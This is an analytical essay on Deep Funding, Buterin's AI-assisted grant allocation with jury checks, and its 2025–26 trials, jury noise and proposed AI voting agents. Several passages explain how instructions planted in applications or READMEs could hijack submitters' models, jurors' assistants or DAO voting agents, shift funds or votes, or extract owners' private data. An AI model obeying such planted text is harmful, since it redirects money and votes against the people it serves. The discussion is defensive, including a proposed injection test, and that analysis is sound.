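Once money depends on a jury's answers, people will try to influence the jury. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) argues that, in general, people stop trying to reflect reality accurately when the stakes on a single measure are high enough. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) listed manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists among the recent scandals around betting platforms. Temperature readings and news reports can determine who wins a bet, as the jury would in Buterin's design.

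Servan-Schreiber, who has worked with prediction markets for 25 years, thinks they can forecast well without real money, and cites an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago. If he is right, a fund could keep its prizes small and give submitters less reason to corrupt the jury. Smaller prizes would do little to reduce the applicants' incentive to corrupt it, because they want the grants themselves.

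The investment firm a16z crypto argues that human committees struggle to resist manipulation when they settle prediction markets. It also criticises letting large holders of the cryptocurrency UMA settle contracts they have bet on, since even fair decisions look suspect when the judge has a stake. A jury for grants would need to exclude anyone who works for an applicant or has entered a list. Drawing jurors at random and keeping their names secret until the round ends would make bribery harder, though an applicant could still advertise a reward for any juror who came forward.

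Applicants may also be able to influence jurors through the language models that Buterin expects them to use. Like the AI judge, these assistants have difficulty separating instructions from material, as Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell confirmed in 2026 research that Willison described. A juror who asks an assistant to summarise two projects gives it text that the applicants wrote. If an instruction planted in that text works on both the submitters' models and the jurors' assistants, the jury's check fails along with the models.

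In the three-project example, suppose the jurors' assistants persuade them that A and B deserve equal credit and that C deserves 18 times as much as B. List 3 then matches the jury perfectly and gets all the weight. Its submitter wins the whole prize, and C gets 90% of the fund. A challenge would not help, because it would send the question back to the same jurors with the same assistants.

Jurors can reduce this risk by reading the original material, which is realistic if each juror answers only a few questions. They can also use assistants from different developers, or the organisers can send challenges to new jurors who work without AI. Removing hidden text from applications would stop the crudest tricks but not goodharting.

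## What trials have found and how the proposal changed in 2026

Deep Funding, which divides money among open-source software projects, is the main test of distilled human judgement so far. Gitcoin, a platform that runs grant rounds mainly for Ethereum, reports in *DeepFunding* that Buterin started it with $250,000. Of this, $170,000 was for the projects, $40,000 for the model that best matched the jury and $40,000 for the best open-source entries.

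The first contest, which closed on 30 June 2025, covered about 4,300 repositories, the online folders where software projects keep their code. It also covered more than 40,000 links recording which projects relied on which. According to its forum thread, *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the contest offered $30,000 in prizes and another $20,000 to people who improved its design. The organisers later changed that design considerably.

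### From a contest to a market

A contest with fixed prizes rewards people for entering many different lists, because someone with ten lists has ten chances to win and loses nothing on those that fail. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta (2025), in *Deep Funding*, gave this as one reason to move to a market in which submitters stake money, so that bad guesses cost them money. In the market, submitters could also limit their trades to projects they knew, whereas the contest made them weigh every project.

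Each project in the market has a token whose payout depends on the share of credit the jury eventually gives the project. If the jury's answers imply 3%, the token pays 3 cents. A trader who expects 3% and sees a price of 2 cents will buy, which pushes the price up, and the final prices determine how the fund is divided. In a second market, traders estimate each project's originality, meaning the fraction of its share it should keep. A third market determines how the rest is divided among the software the project relies on. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a status report from the organisers, gives the example of go-ethereum, a widely used program for running Ethereum. If go-ethereum wins 10% of a $350,000 fund and traders put its originality at 80%, it keeps $28,000 and passes on $7,000.

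In late 2025 the organisers ran a contest and a market side by side on 45 repositories and scored both against the same jury. The contest drew 30 entries, and traders staked over $10,000. The organisers subsidised ten model builders to trade. Five made a profit and three made a small loss. This is weak evidence of skill, although the organisers called it good news. They had also put about $44,000 into the market so that traders would always have someone to trade with, and got back about $38,000. Most of the $6,000 they lost presumably went to traders, so some traders could have made money without special knowledge.

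The winning list set how donations were split among the projects on Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding*, a page where anyone can donate to all of them at once. But the status report describes the next round as the first use of Deep Funding to distribute money, so the sums that went through Drips were probably small. The organisers don't say in their later reports what happened to Buterin's $170,000.

The next round was part of Gitcoin Grants 24 (GG24), which set aside $350,000 for 98 repositories. When the organisers wrote their report, trades totalled only $1,500. The organisers argue that a project that inflates its own price just creates a profit for whoever trades against it. That is true if enough people are trading. A project that pushed its share from 1% to 2% would gain $3,500 in funding. If it paid an average of 1.5 cents per token and each token returned 1 cent, it would have to buy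 700,000 tokens before its trading losses cancelled the gain. That would cost $10,500, seven times the total traded so far. Moving the price would probably take much less with so little trading. Gitcoin kept a safeguard that lets an evaluator's judgement override the price if someone seems to be manipulating the market.

The organisers planned to settle the market and finalise the allocations only after Gitcoin's next round, GG25. As of December 2026, Gitcoin does not appear to have published the final payments for this trial, the largest so far.

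### The jurors

The jury's answers are the weakest part of the trials. Allan Niemerg, who took over collecting jury data for GG24, analysed the earlier answers in *Lessons from Building Verdict* (2026). The first phase had collected about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors in roughly nine months. When jurors compared the same two projects, they disagreed 40% of the time about which was more valuable. Jurors answering at random would disagree 50% of the time. Two jurors who each independently picked the better project 72% of the time would disagree about 40% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be harmless because the projects were nearly equal in value, and some may reflect real differences over what Ethereum needs.

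The jurors were also poor at judging how much better one project was than another. Their median answer was 5 times, but the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a median ratio of only 1.8. If two projects shared $1,000, the weaker one would get $167 under the first ratio and $357 under the second. One juror rated Solidity, the main language for Ethereum's smart contracts, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing them. After the organisers combined that answer with the others, Solidity's share came to about 25% of all the funding, which the software had given the juror no way to foresee.

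In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* (2025), David Gasquez, a data scientist who entered the contest, reported that removing one juror's 17 comparisons, about 4% of the public data, changed the projects' weights by 34% on average. Removing the next most influential juror changed them by about 5%. 78.5% of the pairs had been seen by only one juror, so most answers couldn't be checked against another juror's. Individual jurors were consistent, though, and Gasquez found none who ranked A above B, B above C and C above A.

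Niemerg built a new tool, Verdict, to make the task easier. It opened to the public in December 2025, and Buterin shared the announcement. After about three months, it had about 50 logins and 20 jurors who had finished. The best data came from sessions in which Devansh Mehta, who runs the programme, went through the questions with a software maintainer, a method that doesn't scale. Niemerg concluded that the main obstacle was motivation, since the jurors were unpaid and the experts were busy. Jurors' time is still hard to get, but Buterin was right that AI would make the analysis cheap. Niemerg used an AI agent to check 13,099 links between projects and their dependencies for $10 to $15 in total.

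Niemerg recommended requiring every project to supply a juror before it could receive money. This would produce more answers from people who know the software, but all of these jurors would have a stake in the result. The organisers already accept some risk of bias. A committee of three decides which jurors' answers count, and two of its members come from the Dev Tools Guild, whose own software is competing in the round. The organisers call the committee a stopgap and acknowledge that it holds significant power.

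### How the models shaped the jury's answers

Verdict shows jurors a suggested answer and a short AI-written summary of each project. The summaries were its most popular feature. Niemerg first tried having a language model imitate the ten most active jurors, but it favoured whichever project came first and kept answering "5 times". He then gave the model weights that Gasquez had produced and told it to depart from them less than 10% of the time. The summaries also depended on these weights, because the model that wrote them had each project's rank and examples of how to describe projects at different levels of importance.

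Gasquez was a contestant himself. His method, Arbitron, has nine language models compare pairs of projects, using tools to search the web and GitHub, which hosts most of the code. It led the public leaderboard for most of the late-2025 contest without using any of the jury's answers, and the Drips page lists its weights as the winning ones. The next round's jurors, whose answers determine how models score, therefore saw advice derived from the work of someone whose models they might be judging. If they follow that advice, models that resemble his will score well whether or not they are good.

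Niemerg gives no figure for how often jurors changed their minds after seeing a suggestion. The organisers could find out by hiding the suggestions from half the jurors.

Some evidence comes from the part of the round that divides credit among each project's dependencies. Verdict fills in AI-generated weights for all of them, and maintainers correct the ones they disagree with, typically four to seven out of as many as 70. Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* (2026), guessed that most jurors would change little and used the pre-filled weights as the main predictor. Blending in other public data reduced the error by only 12%. In another entrant's model, a dependency's rank in the pre-filled weights was by far the most useful input. The pre-filled weights may simply be good, and maintainers told Niemerg that the AI nearly always found the most important dependencies, but jurors who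 start from the AI's weights can't test them independently.

The winning model from the trial was also used to screen projects for GG24. It selected 80 of 201 candidates, and the organisers then removed some by hand. They added the 44 repositories from the trial without further checks, along with Deep Funding's own repository. They also used the model to set the market's opening prices. The model was part of the rules of the game, in Buterin's terms, because it excluded 121 projects before any juror or trader could disagree, which is close to the arrangement he had warned against.

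### What counts as success

In the notes *Deep Funding*, Gasquez criticises the noise in jurors' answers, and also objects that the formula for combining those answers has a very large effect on who gets paid and that nobody has settled who should choose it. The late-2025 contest used squared errors, while the market used the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less heavily and so gives extreme answers less influence. Even so, the repository of proposals for changing Ethereum got 30% of the weight, more than the jurors thought reasonable.

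His more basic complaint is that Deep Funding measures success only by agreement with the jury. He also asks why, if the organisers have enough comparisons to link all the projects, they don't skip the market and use those comparisons to set payments directly. This objection is strong for the 98 repositories but weaker for the 3,677 dependency links further down, because no jury could cover them all.

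The GG24 contest showed how easily a leaderboard score can stop reflecting the quality of an entry. On 3 June 2026 the organisers released the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 repositories. One entrant, whose account appears in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, copied those weights, gave the other 48 repositories almost nothing, and took first place on the public leaderboard with an error of almost zero. The same entrant's best error after three months of modelling had been 0.2555. Distributing money by the winning list would be absurd, because nearly half the projects would receive almost nothing. The organisers had held back other jury answers for the final ranking, which is the right defence, but it works only if those answers cover the neglected projects.

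A separate Gitcoin trial in April 2025 had a clearer standard. Data scientists had 36 hours to forecast how an earlier round, GG23, would divide $1.5 million. According to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, the best of 11 models, again by Gasquez, had an error of 0.016, against about 0.04 for random guessing. Models can therefore predict how an existing process will divide money, including any favouritism in it. One reader replied that no funder seemed to want simulated rounds, and that the real test was whether anyone would pay for them. Live Bitcoin News reported in *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* that Buterin thought the challenge worth refining and wanted to see a version with a prediction market.

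### No test of planted instructions

The published results from these trials don't include a test of resistance to planted instructions, the danger that prompted Buterin's September 2025 posts. The models used by Arbitron, a leading contestant, could look up projects on GitHub. Verdict, the assistant advising the jury, wrote summaries that drew on each project's README, the introductory page that its developers write. An instruction planted in a README could have reached both systems.

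The organisers could easily run a test by adding a few invented projects with planted instructions to a practice round and checking whether those projects' shares rose, first in the submitted lists and then in the jury's answers.

The subject came up once, in an entry that had little to do with the contest. One participant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* presented an app that asks an AI what portion of world GDP each user is worth and divides donations accordingly. Its main protection against prompt injection is letting people vote to ban offenders. The app is a very clear example of what Buterin called naive AI governance.

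### Personal voting agents and the two-layer design

In February 2026 Buterin published a post on Ethereum and AI that addressed the shortage of human attention, the same problem that Verdict ran into. DAO members usually deal with it by delegating their votes to someone who has time to study the proposals, but a few delegates can then end up controlling the organisation. Buterin proposed instead that each member have a personal AI agent that votes as its owner would. These agents became known as "AI stewards".

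He also proposed splitting governance into two layers. The first is an open market that takes action. Anyone can enter it with any model, and participants gain or lose according to how well they do. The second is an anonymous vote that sets the preferences the market has to serve. Deep Funding already works roughly this way, with traders acting in the market and jurors setting the preferences. Unlike a jury, a vote can include every member, and personal agents would make it practical to consult them often.

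Anonymity protects the vote from bribery if members cannot prove how they voted, because a briber then cannot tell whether a bribe worked. With agents, however, a briber could pay members to install a particular agent and let it vote for them.

Buterin's objection still partly applies to personal agents, because a planted instruction can trick them too, but an attacker gains less by fooling one. Suppose a DAO has 1,000 members with one vote each, and a planted instruction works on 2% of their agents, about the rate that Gray Swan measured for Claude Opus 5. The attacker gains about 20 votes, enough to swing only a close decision. If a single AI controlled the fund, the attacker would have a 2% chance of deciding the outcome outright.

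This protection depends on the agents failing independently. If 600 members run their agents on the same model and the instruction reliably works on that model, the attacker has a majority. The agents would vary somewhat with their owners' preferences, but an attacker could still test instructions on the shared model. Many DAOs also weight votes by coins held, so a large holder's agent might control thousands of votes and be well worth attacking. And an agent that has enough information about its owner to vote for them holds a lot of private data, which a planted instruction could make it reveal, as in the ChatGPT calendar demonstration.

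Another objection is that voting should stay with people even if the agents are perfectly secure. Members often work out what they think by reading a proposal and arguing about it, and an agent that infers their views from the past skips that step. It may predict how they would have voted last year and miss the argument that would have changed their minds. Members who stop following the decisions will also find it harder to notice their agents' mistakes. Buterin has shared some of this worry since his 2023 essay, and he titled a March 2026 talk "AI With Us, Not Without Us".

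The objection is weaker because many members don't vote now, and those who delegate have already handed the decision to someone whose interests may differ from theirs. An agent could handle routine votes and refer the important or doubtful ones to its owner, who would then have more say than by delegating. But people who receive a steady stream of requests may approve them without reading, as Miyamura warned about ChatGPT's users. The maintainers who used Verdict did correct the AI's weights where they had information it lacked, in one case about upcoming work. But they were experts judging their own software, often with an organiser beside them, and a DAO member considering the month's fortieth proposal would have neither that expertise nor that help.
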